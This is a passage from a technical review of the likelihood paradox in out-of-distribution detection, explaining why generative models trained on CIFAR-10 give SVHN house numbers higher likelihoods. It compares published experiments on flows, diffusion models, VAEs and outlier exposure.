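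Even a far smaller weight would be enough. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a log-likelihood about 707 nats per image lower than the Glow trained on SVHN did. Mixing in the SVHN model with a weight of *e*⁻⁷⁰⁷, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷, would therefore give house numbers the likelihood that the CIFAR-10 model gave them. The average inversion would disappear only if the weight fell to roughly 10⁻¹³⁰⁰.

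No ordinary check on a generative model would find such an error. Papers usually report bits per dimension to two or three decimal places. A change of 0.001 is about 2.1 nats per image, which is two million times the effect of the one-in-a-million mixture. Over all 50,000 training photographs, the exact model's log-likelihood is only 0.05 nats higher than the mixture's, which is almost no evidence. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the exact model would take about three million photographs. Inspecting generated images would be just as slow, since only one in a million would be a house number. If the mixture weight were 10⁻³⁰⁷ instead of one in a million, neither method could ever work.

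Training on photographs cannot reliably remove the error either, because removing it improves the loss by only a millionth of a nat, while the log-likelihoods of individual photographs differ by hundreds of nats. Training that also includes house numbers can lower their density directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with PixelCNN++, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with a flow, and found that it did not reduce the model's likelihood on familiar images. They conclude that existing families of models contain equally good solutions without the inversion, but that the usual combination of architecture and maximum-likelihood training does not produce them.

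This is good evidence for the estimation reading's claim that the training photographs do not determine the density of house numbers. It is also compatible with the design reading, because something other than the data must select one solution from many equally good ones. Zhang and colleagues note that maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for missing real data but barely penalises it for spreading some probability elsewhere. This does not explain why the excess probability falls on house numbers rather than on some other small set of images.

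### Overlap from noise and overlap from stray images

In reply to the disjoint-support argument, Le Lan and Dinh note that adding slight Gaussian noise makes all supports overlap. They also distrust geometric intuition about which image distributions are disjoint, because the Gaussian annulus theorem shows how badly such intuition can fail in high dimensions. But overlap only guarantees that the density at house numbers is positive, and an inversion requires it to be high.

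A short calculation shows how much noise this would take. Suppose we add noise of standard deviation *σ* to every possible photograph, and let *r* be the distance from some house number to the nearest photograph without noise. The noisy density at the house number is at most what it would be if every photograph lay at that distance:

$$\log p_\sigma(\text{house number})\le-\frac D2\log 2\pi\sigma^2-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

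The average log-density of the noisy photographs themselves is minus the entropy of the noise, minus at most the entropy of the stored photographs. The 2018 Glow's score limits the latter to about 7,400 nats per image. Subtracting the two gives a limit on the house number's advantage:

$$\Delta\le\frac D2+7{,}400-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\approx 8{,}900-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is positive only if *r* is less than about 133*σ*, so the house number and its nearest photograph can differ by at most about 2.4*σ* per value (root mean square) across the 3,072 values. If they differ by ten brightness levels per value, the noise needs a standard deviation of more than four levels. Noise of a tenth of a level would put the house number about 15 million nats below that limit of 8,900. Overlap from slight noise can therefore produce an inversion only if house numbers already lie extremely close to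 possible photographs.

Le Lan and Dinh have a stronger point in saying that anomalies may have a non-zero probability under the data distribution. If CIFAR-10 sometimes included stray images distributed like SVHN, its true density would have the same form as the mixture above, and the share of strays would have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ to rule out an average inversion. It is reasonable to expect no house numbers in CIFAR-10, but that expectation does not establish a probability so close to zero.

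The answer also depends on what "the CIFAR-10 distribution" means. CIFAR-10 is a finite dataset, so its distribution has to be defined by an imagined process that produces more images. If every image must show one of the ten classes, the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN may well be disjoint, and the inversion is an estimation error. If the process makes mistakes at any realistic rate, and those mistakes include images like SVHN's, the exact density has the inversion too.

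### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree with Zhang and colleagues that the supports are probably disjoint. They try to explain how a model can give house numbers high likelihood yet never generate one. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so the region around the house numbers must have very little volume. This is possible if the model concentrates its density there around a low-dimensional set.

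Their illustration is a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one has weight 1 − *δ* and is shaped like a pancake, with standard deviation *σ* in two directions and a much smaller *ε* in the third. The unfamiliar one has the tiny weight *δ* and is shaped like a needle, with standard deviation *σ* in one direction and *ε* in the other two. The ratio of their peak densities is

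$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{pancake})}\approx\delta\,\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With *σ* = 1, *ε* = 10⁻⁸ and *δ* = 10⁻⁶, the needle is a hundred times denser, but only one sample in a million comes from it. Each additional thin direction multiplies the density ratio by *σ*/*ε*. If the unfamiliar component has 100 more thin directions than the familiar one, a *σ*/*ε* of only 10 gives them equal densities even when the unfamiliar component has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

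*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images with the highest density under trained diffusion models and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. These images had higher densities than the models' ordinary samples. Simpler images, as measured by compressed file size, tended to have higher densities.

### Estimating local intrinsic dimension

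The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the number of directions in which data vary near it. It is 2 on the pancake and 1 on the needle. Doubling the radius of a small ball around a point multiplies the probability inside by about 2 to the power of the LID, provided the ball is wider than the thin directions. When the LID is low, the probability inside therefore grows slowly as the ball expands. Kamkari and colleagues use this to detect regions with high density but little probability.

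Standard methods estimate LID from neighbouring data points, but an OOD image has no neighbours in the training set, and the model does not generate any. Kamkari and colleagues therefore read the LID off the trained model:

- For a flow, they compute the Jacobian of the map from noise to images. Its singular values measure how much the map stretches small steps in different directions, and values near zero correspond to directions in which the density is thin. The estimate is the number of singular values above a threshold *τ*.
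- For a diffusion model, they add faint noise to the image many times and record the correction that the network proposes for each noisy copy. These corrections should point straight back towards the surface around which the model concentrates its density. The number of independent directions among them estimates how many dimensions the surface lacks, and subtracting it from the total gives the LID.

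To choose *τ*, they first estimate the average LID of the training images by applying local principal component analysis to each image's neighbours. They then adjust *τ* until the model's estimates for 80 training images have the same average. This method recovered the correct dimension on artificial data with 800 values per data point and between 50 and 200 true dimensions. On photographs, the estimator for diffusion models gives very different numbers from established methods, though detection only requires it to order images correctly.

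The detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and LID are both above their thresholds. Random noise has too low a likelihood, and images of house numbers should have too low an LID. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of the likelihood alone. Kamkari and colleagues used neural spline flows because their Glow models generated images with visible artefacts.

| Training data | OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both thresholds |
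|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The likelihood columns show that diffusion models, which generated much better images than the flows, had an equally strong inversion on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Computing their likelihoods more accurately did not change the order. Li and colleagues likewise report that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can fail badly. The mixture example shows why a better fit need not help.

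The two-threshold results are less impressive than they look. Many settings of the two thresholds produce the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues use the OOD images themselves to pick the setting that catches the most of them. The combined score therefore can't be worse than the better of its two parts, since either threshold can be set to accept everything. For the flow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LID alone already gives 0.936. With the datasets swapped, LID alone gives 0.014, and the combined result comes entirely from the likelihood. A user who doesn't know which kind of OOD data to expect would have to fix both thresholds in advance and would probably do worse.

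Reversing the flow's likelihood test on CIFAR-10 against SVHN would give 0.937, so LID adds nothing to the reversed test there. It adds more for FashionMNIST against MNIST with the diffusion model, where the reversed test would give 0.760. The results fit the claim that SVHN images lie in regions of low LID, but the method barely separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, two datasets whose images are about equally complex.

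### The models' own samples

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the explanation, because the models also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to their own generated images. The table gives the AUROC of the flow's likelihood, first with real test images as the familiar data and then with generated ones.

| Training data | OOD data | Real test images | Generated images |
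|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.970 |

A model's density is by definition exact for its own samples, so estimation error cannot explain the right-hand column. The model is a distribution over 3,072 values whose samples roughly resemble photographs, yet its exact density is almost always higher for house numbers. This is the best support in these experiments for the exact-density reading because it shows that such distributions exist outside toy examples, though it does not show that real photographs follow one.

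The same table is also evidence of poor fit, since the two columns would agree if the models matched their training distributions. The flow trained on MNIST gives nearly every real digit a higher likelihood than the clothing images, and nearly every generated digit a lower one. Kamkari and colleagues suggest a possible reason. A flow generates images from latent values with a standard deviation of 1, but the values that encode fine detail in real images cluster tightly around zero, which raises the likelihood of those images. The generated images would then contain fine-scale variation that real images lack.

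So the experiment does not refute Zhang and colleagues. Kamkari and colleagues themselves say that the learned density is much too high around the house numbers, where the true density should be close to zero. That is an estimation error, even if the region contains very little probability mass.

### Why likelihood rewards thin densities

In *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, the same group (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) separately shows how maximum-likelihood training can go wrong even with unlimited data. They start from the common hypothesis that images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has values. Such a surface has no volume in the full space. A model can therefore concentrate its probability ever closer to the surface and raise the density there without limit, while the total probability stays at 1.

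In the simplest example from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, the data take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow Gaussian bump at each value. Giving the bumps the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats. Halving the width of both bumps raises it by log 2, or 0.69 nats. A model with the wrong weights and bumps half as wide therefore scores higher than one with the right weights, and the bumps can keep narrowing forever. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on these data, it gave the value 1 a probability of only 0.53, even after they rounded its output to the nearer value.

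The log-likelihood gained by narrowing the density grows with the number of dimensions. If photographs lay on a 20-dimensional surface (the number Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used for their image models), halving the density's thickness in the other 3,052 directions would add about 2,100 nats per image. Getting the distribution along the surface right would add very little by comparison.

The theorem applies to any smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it is the true one. For each such distribution, some sequence of densities approaches it while growing to infinity at every point of the surface. The proof constructs this sequence by adding Gaussian noise to the distribution and shrinking the noise towards zero. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) illustrates the result with two sequences, one approaching a distribution with two peaks and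 the other a distribution with three, although the true distribution has only one.

A test set does not reveal the problem, because test images lie on the same surface and also receive enormous densities. In ordinary overfitting, the model memorises training examples and test likelihoods fall. Maximum likelihood is usually justified on the grounds that raising the likelihood reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model. That justification fails here because the divergence from data on a surface to any full-dimensional density is infinite.

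Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recommend first compressing the data to a few dimensions, then fitting the density to the compressed data. On CIFAR-10, adding a flow to the compressed codes of a VAE lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and real images from 270 to 175. A larger VAE trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which removes the mismatch in dimension, still had a distance of 258. Noise improved the reported scores of an autoregressive model, although the researchers mark some of that model's scores as unreliable.

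The theorem is only a guide to the models in the inversion experiments. Stored images have whole-number pixel values, and researchers usually spread each value over an interval one brightness level wide before training a flow. On such data the average score cannot fall below zero bits per dimension, so the likelihood cannot grow without limit. The theorem also concerns errors along the surface of the familiar data. Away from that surface, the densities in its sequences fall to zero, which would give house numbers the low likelihood they should have. The theorem therefore supports the estimation reading's claim that a good test likelihood does not guarantee a correct density, but it does not predict the inversion.

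The high learned density around house numbers in particular still needs an explanation. Kamkari, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, says that the geometric account explains only why models never generate such images. Kamkari attributes the high likelihoods to networks that rely too heavily on fine-scale patterns common to all natural images, which is the design reading. *The Signal in the Noise* lists estimation error and the dominance of such low-level features as separate explanations of the inversion, but the dominance of these features could be what causes the estimation error.

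## Changing the architecture or the training data

Training on photographs barely constrains the density a model assigns to images of house numbers, so that density must come largely from the model's architecture and training method. If the failure is due to design rather than principle, a better architecture or training method should stop the model from assigning higher density to house numbers than to photographs.

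### How a coupling layer reaches a high likelihood

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko and colleagues worked out what a coupling layer must do to give an image a high likelihood. If *x*<sub>id</sub> are the pixel values that the layer copies, *x*<sub>change</sub> the ones hidden from its network, and *t* and *s* the network's shifts and log-scales, the layer computes

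$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

Large scales raise the volume term, but they also push the outputs away from the centre of the latent Gaussian, which lowers the latent term. With large scales, the outputs stay near the centre only if *x*<sub>change</sub> + *t* is close to zero, which means that −*t* accurately predicts the hidden values. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones.

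For a single layer whose outputs go straight to a standard Gaussian, this is easy to quantify. If the typical prediction error is *e*, the best scale is 1/*e*, and halving the error adds one bit to the log-likelihood of each hidden value. By this measure, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension in 2018 corresponds to errors on house numbers about half as large as those on photographs. A real flow stacks many layers, so the figure is only a guide. But Lu and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 between Glow's volume term and its full log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 photographs, against 0.588 for the latent term. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings; it is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.)

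Kirichenko and colleagues found two ways in which coupling layers predict hidden pixels, and both work on unfamiliar images. The first uses neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours. RealNVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and its scales were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour. RealNVP and Glow also hide whole channels, but only after a step that moves neighbouring pixels into different channels, so hidden pixels still have visible neighbours.

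The second way appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the image instead. In a three-layer flow trained on clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, but the second and third layers predicted their halves almost perfectly. A network trained only on clothing cannot predict the top of a 7 from the bottom, so the researchers infer that the first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half and that the second layer decoded it, which they call co-adaptation.

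These flows do learn something about content. The researchers took a flow trained on CelebA portraits, replaced the latent values for a small square in the middle of an image with random ones, and mapped the result back to pixels. The flow put a face in the square and left the rest of the picture almost unchanged, even when the picture came from SVHN or CIFAR-10. But the same kind of flow gave almost every SVHN house number a higher likelihood than almost every portrait, with an AUROC of 0.063.

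### Altered masks and restricted networks

If the inversion occurs because pixels are easy to predict, making them harder to predict should help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of identical size with three patterns of hidden pixels, or masks, including the standard checkerboard. The horizontal mask hid half of the image at a time, which removed most visible neighbours but allowed co-adaptation. The cycle-mask divided the image into quadrants and updated each from the previous one, so information about a quadrant had to pass through several layers before it could affect that quadrant again.

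In a separate experiment, they added a narrow layer, or bottleneck, to the networks inside the coupling layers. The visible pixels had to pass through as few as 10 values for clothing and 30 for portraits, so the network could not simply copy its input to its output.

| Design | Trained on FashionMNIST: which has the higher likelihood on average? | Trained on CelebA: which has the higher likelihood on average? |
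|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST | SVHN |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST, by less | SVHN, by less |
| Cycle-mask | FashionMNIST | SVHN, slightly |
| Narrow bottleneck | FashionMNIST | SVHN, slightly |

The clothing results support the design reading, because the inversion went away even though the training data and the score stayed the same. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of the digits fell but the likelihood of the clothing did not change, so the clothing images had not determined what likelihood the model should give the digits. This also supports the estimation reading.

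Neither change was enough on the portraits, and the researchers say their modifications do not fully resolve the problem. They published the results as histograms without AUROCs and did not test the modified flows on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In both tests, the unfamiliar images were simpler than the training images. A flow that can no longer exploit smooth patches will give simple images less of an advantage, whether or not it has learned what clothes look like.

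### Features that all images share

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much of the likelihood such local patterns explain. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. In CIFAR-10, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images (the large general collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn), these differences cluster around zero, most tightly in SVHN because its images are smoothest. Adding up the log-frequencies of the differences over an image gives a crude score with no information about objects, yet its Spearman correlation with Glow's likelihoods was above 0.83. For a small version of Glow that processed each 8 by 8 patch separately, the correlation was above 0.95.

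They also separated texture from content using the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its peaks. An image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks like the second picture. Glow's likelihoods for these mixed images had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihoods for the pictures that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with its likelihoods for those that supplied the phases.

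Given this, it should make little difference which images a Glow model trains on, as Schirrmeister and colleagues found. Models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. The Tiny Images model scored CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.41 bits per dimension, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself scored them at 3.40. Training on CIFAR-10 specifically improved the score by 0.01 bits per dimension, or about 31 bits per image. The Tiny Images model scored house numbers at 2.34 bits per dimension, which is 1.07 better than its score for the photographs and almost exactly the gap measured in 2018. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 therefore behaves much like a model of images in general.

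The researchers built a Glow with fully connected networks to test whether convolution is responsible. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so it is suited to local patterns, while a fully connected network treats all pixels alike.

| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

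Changing the network turned a strong inversion into fairly good detection, but the new, fully connected model fits the clothing images far worse, by 1.9 bits per value or about 1,500 bits per image. It also had a quarter as many steps at each scale, and its linear mixing steps stayed at their random starting values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution. Schirrmeister and colleagues designed the model to expose the effect of architecture and did not aim for a good fit. The result shows that the inversion on this pair depends on the network. It is unknown whether a fully connected flow that fitted as well as the convolutional one would still detect the digits.

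Glow represents some of what distinguishes photographs from house numbers. It processes an image at three scales, setting aside half of the remaining values after each of the first two, so a quarter of the original values reach the last scale. The log-likelihood is the sum of a contribution from each scale. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the whole likelihood had an AUROC of 0.088, while the last scale's contribution alone had an AUROC of 0.929. The contributions from the first two scales vary so much more from image to image that they dominate the total.

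### Hierarchical autoencoders

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the same imbalance in models without coupling layers. In a hierarchical VAE, the lowest layer of codes describes fine detail, and each higher layer summarizes the one below it more abstractly.

They trained one such model on clothing and another on digits, then compared the features the two models computed from the same images. Features in the early layers were strongly correlated between the models, and the correlation dropped in later layers. The clothing model also reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well. When the researchers kept only the higher codes of a digit and sampled the lower ones from the model's distribution given the higher ones, the reconstructions looked more like clothing. In a model of portraits, the same procedure first replaced sunglasses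 with ordinary glasses, which are more common, and then removed them.

The likelihood bound adds up a log-ratio for each number in each code, so layers with many numbers dominate the total. The higher codes have so little influence because hierarchical VAEs usually have fewer numbers in their higher layers, where the information about content tends to be.

Havtorn and colleagues use this to build another score. Let ℒ be the usual bound, and let ℒ<sup>>*k*</sup> be the bound computed with the lowest *k* layers of codes drawn from the model's expectations instead of from the image. Their score is

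$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

A large value means that the higher codes alone predict the image badly and it needs its own low-level codes, so it may be OOD. The log-likelihood log *p*(*x*) appears in both bounds and cancels, leaving terms that compare the codes inferred from the image with the codes that would be correct under the model.

Havtorn and colleagues regard a high likelihood for unfamiliar data as expected and even desirable, because good low-level features should describe many kinds of image. If they are right, removing the inversion would not make a hierarchical VAE better. They make detection work by replacing the likelihood with a different score, and so concede much of the case against using the likelihood.

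### A Gaussian with the same failures

All the models so far are deep networks, but Wang and colleagues showed that a single multivariate Gaussian fitted directly to the pixel values fails in the same way. The table compares the AUROC of the Gaussian's likelihood with that of PixelCNN++.

| Training data | OOD data | Gaussian | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.88 |
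| CelebA | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The Gaussian reproduces both the successes and the failures. It has no convolutions or coupling layers, so these cannot be the cause of its failures. Faulty optimisation cannot be the cause either, because the best fit follows directly from the mean and covariance of the training images.

For a Gaussian, the average advantage of the unfamiliar data has an exact formula. If *P* has covariance Σ<sub>P</sub>, *Q* has covariance Σ<sub>Q</sub>, and *δ* is the difference between their means, then in *D* dimensions

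$$\Delta=\tfrac12\Big[D-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q\big)-\delta^{\top}\Sigma_P^{-1}\delta\Big]$$

The trace is the sum of 3,072 ratios, one for each direction in which photographs vary. Each ratio is the variance of the house numbers in that direction divided by the variance of the photographs. If the two collections have equal means, an inversion occurs whenever the ratios average less than 1. Photographs vary a great deal in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in most of the others, which describe fine texture. Every direction counts equally in the average, so the low ratios of smooth images in the many texture directions can outweigh large ratios in a few others.

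This is the 2018 variance argument without the assumption that pixels are uncorrelated, so it is compatible with Lu and colleagues' faint-noise experiment.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to doubt that the failures come from any flaw in deep generative models, and suggest that the counterintuitive geometry of high dimensions is a better explanation. The Gaussian shows that the inversion doesn't require a particular kind of neural network. But photographs are nothing like samples from a Gaussian, so this isn't evidence about their exact density. A model that records only the correlations between pairs of pixels gives house numbers a high density, and the measurements on Glow suggest that much larger models get most of their likelihood from similar information.

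The Gaussian also contains enough information to distinguish the two datasets. Wang and colleagues subtracted from each pixel value the Gaussian's prediction based on earlier pixels, then tested the residuals for correlation. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.02 to 0.95. They point out that doing well on such a benchmark does not require modeling what a picture shows.

### Doubts about energy-based models

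One family, energy-based models, appeared to avoid this failure. An energy-based model computes a single number *E*(*x*), the energy, for each input *x*, and its density is proportional to *e*<sup>−*E*(*x*)</sup>. The constant that would make the total probability 1 is usually impractical to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. Researchers had reported that certain large energy-based models trained on natural images gave lower likelihoods to unfamiliar images such as house numbers.

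This would support the design reading if those lower likelihoods were correct. To check, Wang and colleagues tested an energy-based model on data with a known density. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and drew 80,000 images from it. They then trained the energy-based model and a PixelCNN++ on those images. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's code to zero and decoding the result. Codes near zero are the most probable, so these outliers tend to have a higher density than ordinary samples under the true distribution, and an accurate model ought to show an inversion.

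Both models generally gave the outliers higher likelihoods. But the energy-based model's likelihoods for outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more than the true likelihoods did, so it had underestimated the density of the outliers relative to the ordinary samples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, which they think influences the model more than the data does in regions where a small training set has no examples.

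So a model can rank house numbers below photographs because it is biased against such images, even if its density is no more accurate. The experiment does not establish that this happened with real photographs. It used one artificial distribution, and the researchers knew its density only through lower bounds. They could not run the reverse test, with an energy-based model as the true distribution, because sampling from one relies on ad hoc procedures such as stopping a random process early. They expect VAEs and autoregressive models to make mistakes of their own.

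### Training against chosen outliers

The other option is to change the data. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a model on familiar data together with a second collection of outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general objective, which for a density model becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(x')\big]$$

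The first part is ordinary maximum likelihood. The second penalises the model for giving high likelihoods to the outliers, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues used a margin loss, which penalises the model unless the outliers score worse than the familiar images by a set amount. Their outliers came from Tiny Images, with the CIFAR images removed.

Training a model to assign low likelihood to one set of outliers does not reliably lower the likelihood of others, so the choice of outliers matters a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on CIFAR-10 while lowering the likelihood of portraits. The model separated the portraits from CIFAR-10 completely, but it gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs. When they used house numbers as the training outliers instead, the model gave portraits about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10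 photographs.

A broad collection of outliers works better. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny Images, using both the margin loss and a loss of their own. For their own loss, they took the difference between the log-likelihoods that the CIFAR-10 model and a separate, general Glow trained on Tiny Images gave each outlier. They divided this difference by 1,000 and used it as the input to an ordinary classification loss, so that the CIFAR-10 model had to give outliers a much lower likelihood than the general model did. The table gives the AUROC of the resulting models' plain likelihood. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

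| OOD data | Glow, no outliers | Glow, margin loss | Glow, loss of Schirrmeister and colleagues | PixelCNN++, margin loss of Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 | 0.685 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 | 0.909 |

This is the clearest demonstration that a flow's likelihood over all 3,072 dimensions can be higher for photographs than for house numbers. The improvement also holds for datasets other than the one used for training, although CIFAR-100 is an easy test because its images come from the same source as the outliers.

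The method gives up the original idea of detecting novelty from familiar data alone. A flow trained this way still has a density that integrates to 1, but the second part of the objective pulls it away from the density of photographs and towards something more like a comparison between photographs and images in general. That comparison depends on a guess about *q*, the distribution of unfamiliar data, which the user makes by choosing the outliers. The results therefore provide little evidence about what maximum likelihood would learn with a better architecture.

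### Simple images rank higher

In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu and colleagues looked for the effect within CIFAR-10 alone. They sorted its test photographs by the density that each of several models gave them. The models included PixelCNN++, Glow, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image's pixels in order as a language model predicts words. They also included I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn useful features from unlabelled pictures but do not generate images.

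These last two have no likelihood, so Lu and colleagues constructed a score that imitates the formula for a flow. It combines a simple reference density in feature space with a term for how much the network stretches space around the image. This gives the exact likelihood for an invertible map, but if the network discards information, the result may not add up to 1, and the researchers do not treat it as a normalized density.

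The table compares the models' rankings with each other and with two measures of simplicity: small file size after JPEG compression and small differences between neighbouring pixels. All the numbers are Spearman correlations over CIFAR-10 test images, with signs chosen so that a positive value means simpler images get higher scores.

| Model | Small JPEG file | Small pixel differences | Diffusion model's ranking | iGPT's ranking |
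|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.49 | | 0.75 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Photographs with plain backgrounds rank first, and cluttered or heavily textured ones rank last. The agreement of 0.89 between PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model is surprising because the two models work very differently and the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet.

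DINOv2 is the exception. Its ranking had almost no correlation with those of PixelCNN++, the diffusion model and iGPT (between −0.07 and −0.02), and a moderate one with I-JEPA's (0.42). Lu and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's inductive bias and to the enlargement of small CIFAR-10 images to the much higher resolution it expects. Enlargement cannot be the whole reason, since they also enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model. On full-size ImageNet photographs, however, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model all correlated with each other (0.54 to 0.57) and with JPEG simplicity (0.51 to 0.66).

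In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) tested a newer kind of model, a rectified flow, which learns to move noise to images along nearly straight paths. Recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use this method. Rao and Moyer trained a rectified flow on CIFAR-10 and computed log-likelihoods for held-out photographs by adding up the change in volume along each path. The photographs with the highest likelihoods were visibly simpler than those with the lowest. However, Rao and Moyer showed only example images with their compressed sizes, did not report a correlation, and estimated the volume change from only two random vectors at each step. Their results suggest that current designs still tend to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, but do not measure how strong this tendency is.

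None of these correlations shows that the densities are wrong. The negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability is the length, in bits, of the shortest code that a compressor based on the model could give it. A JPEG file is also a code for the image, though a lossy one. Images that are easy for one competent compressor should mostly be easy for another, so we should expect a good model's code lengths to correlate highly with JPEG file sizes. The exact density of photographs may also be higher for simple ones, as the comparison of grass with a plain wall suggested. The scores for I-JEPA and DINOv2 are even weaker evidence, because they need not be densities and so cannot show a fault in likelihoods.

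### Training on complex images only

To test whether the rankings come from the training data, Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density under a fully trained model, which were the most complex ones. They also trained models on the single image with the lowest density, which was the same for iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow. The table gives the correlation between each new model's ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images and the ranking from full training. Where there are two numbers, they come from two widely separated points in training.

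| Model | Most complex 10% | One image | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

The 10% experiment is strong evidence because the selection rule is known. The rule excludes any photograph to which the original model gave a density above the cut-off, so the distribution behind the new training set has zero density there, whatever the true distribution of photographs is. An exact density would rank every such photograph last. The retrained Glow ranks them above the complex images it was trained on, in practically the same order as before. This inversion within CIFAR-10 must be an estimation error. The argument does not need the untestable assumption of Zhang and colleagues, because the selection rule guarantees that the supports are separate.

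The error also has little effect on the training loss. Restricting a distribution to a tenth of its probability multiplies the density of everything that remains by ten. A model that ignored the restriction and modelled all CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly would have a log-likelihood log 10, or 2.3 nats, lower per image than the exact restricted distribution. That is about 0.001 bits per dimension, so maximum-likelihood training does little to correct it. The experiment shows that trained models give simple images high densities even when the exact density would be zero, though it does not prove that house numbers have zero density under the true distribution of photographs.

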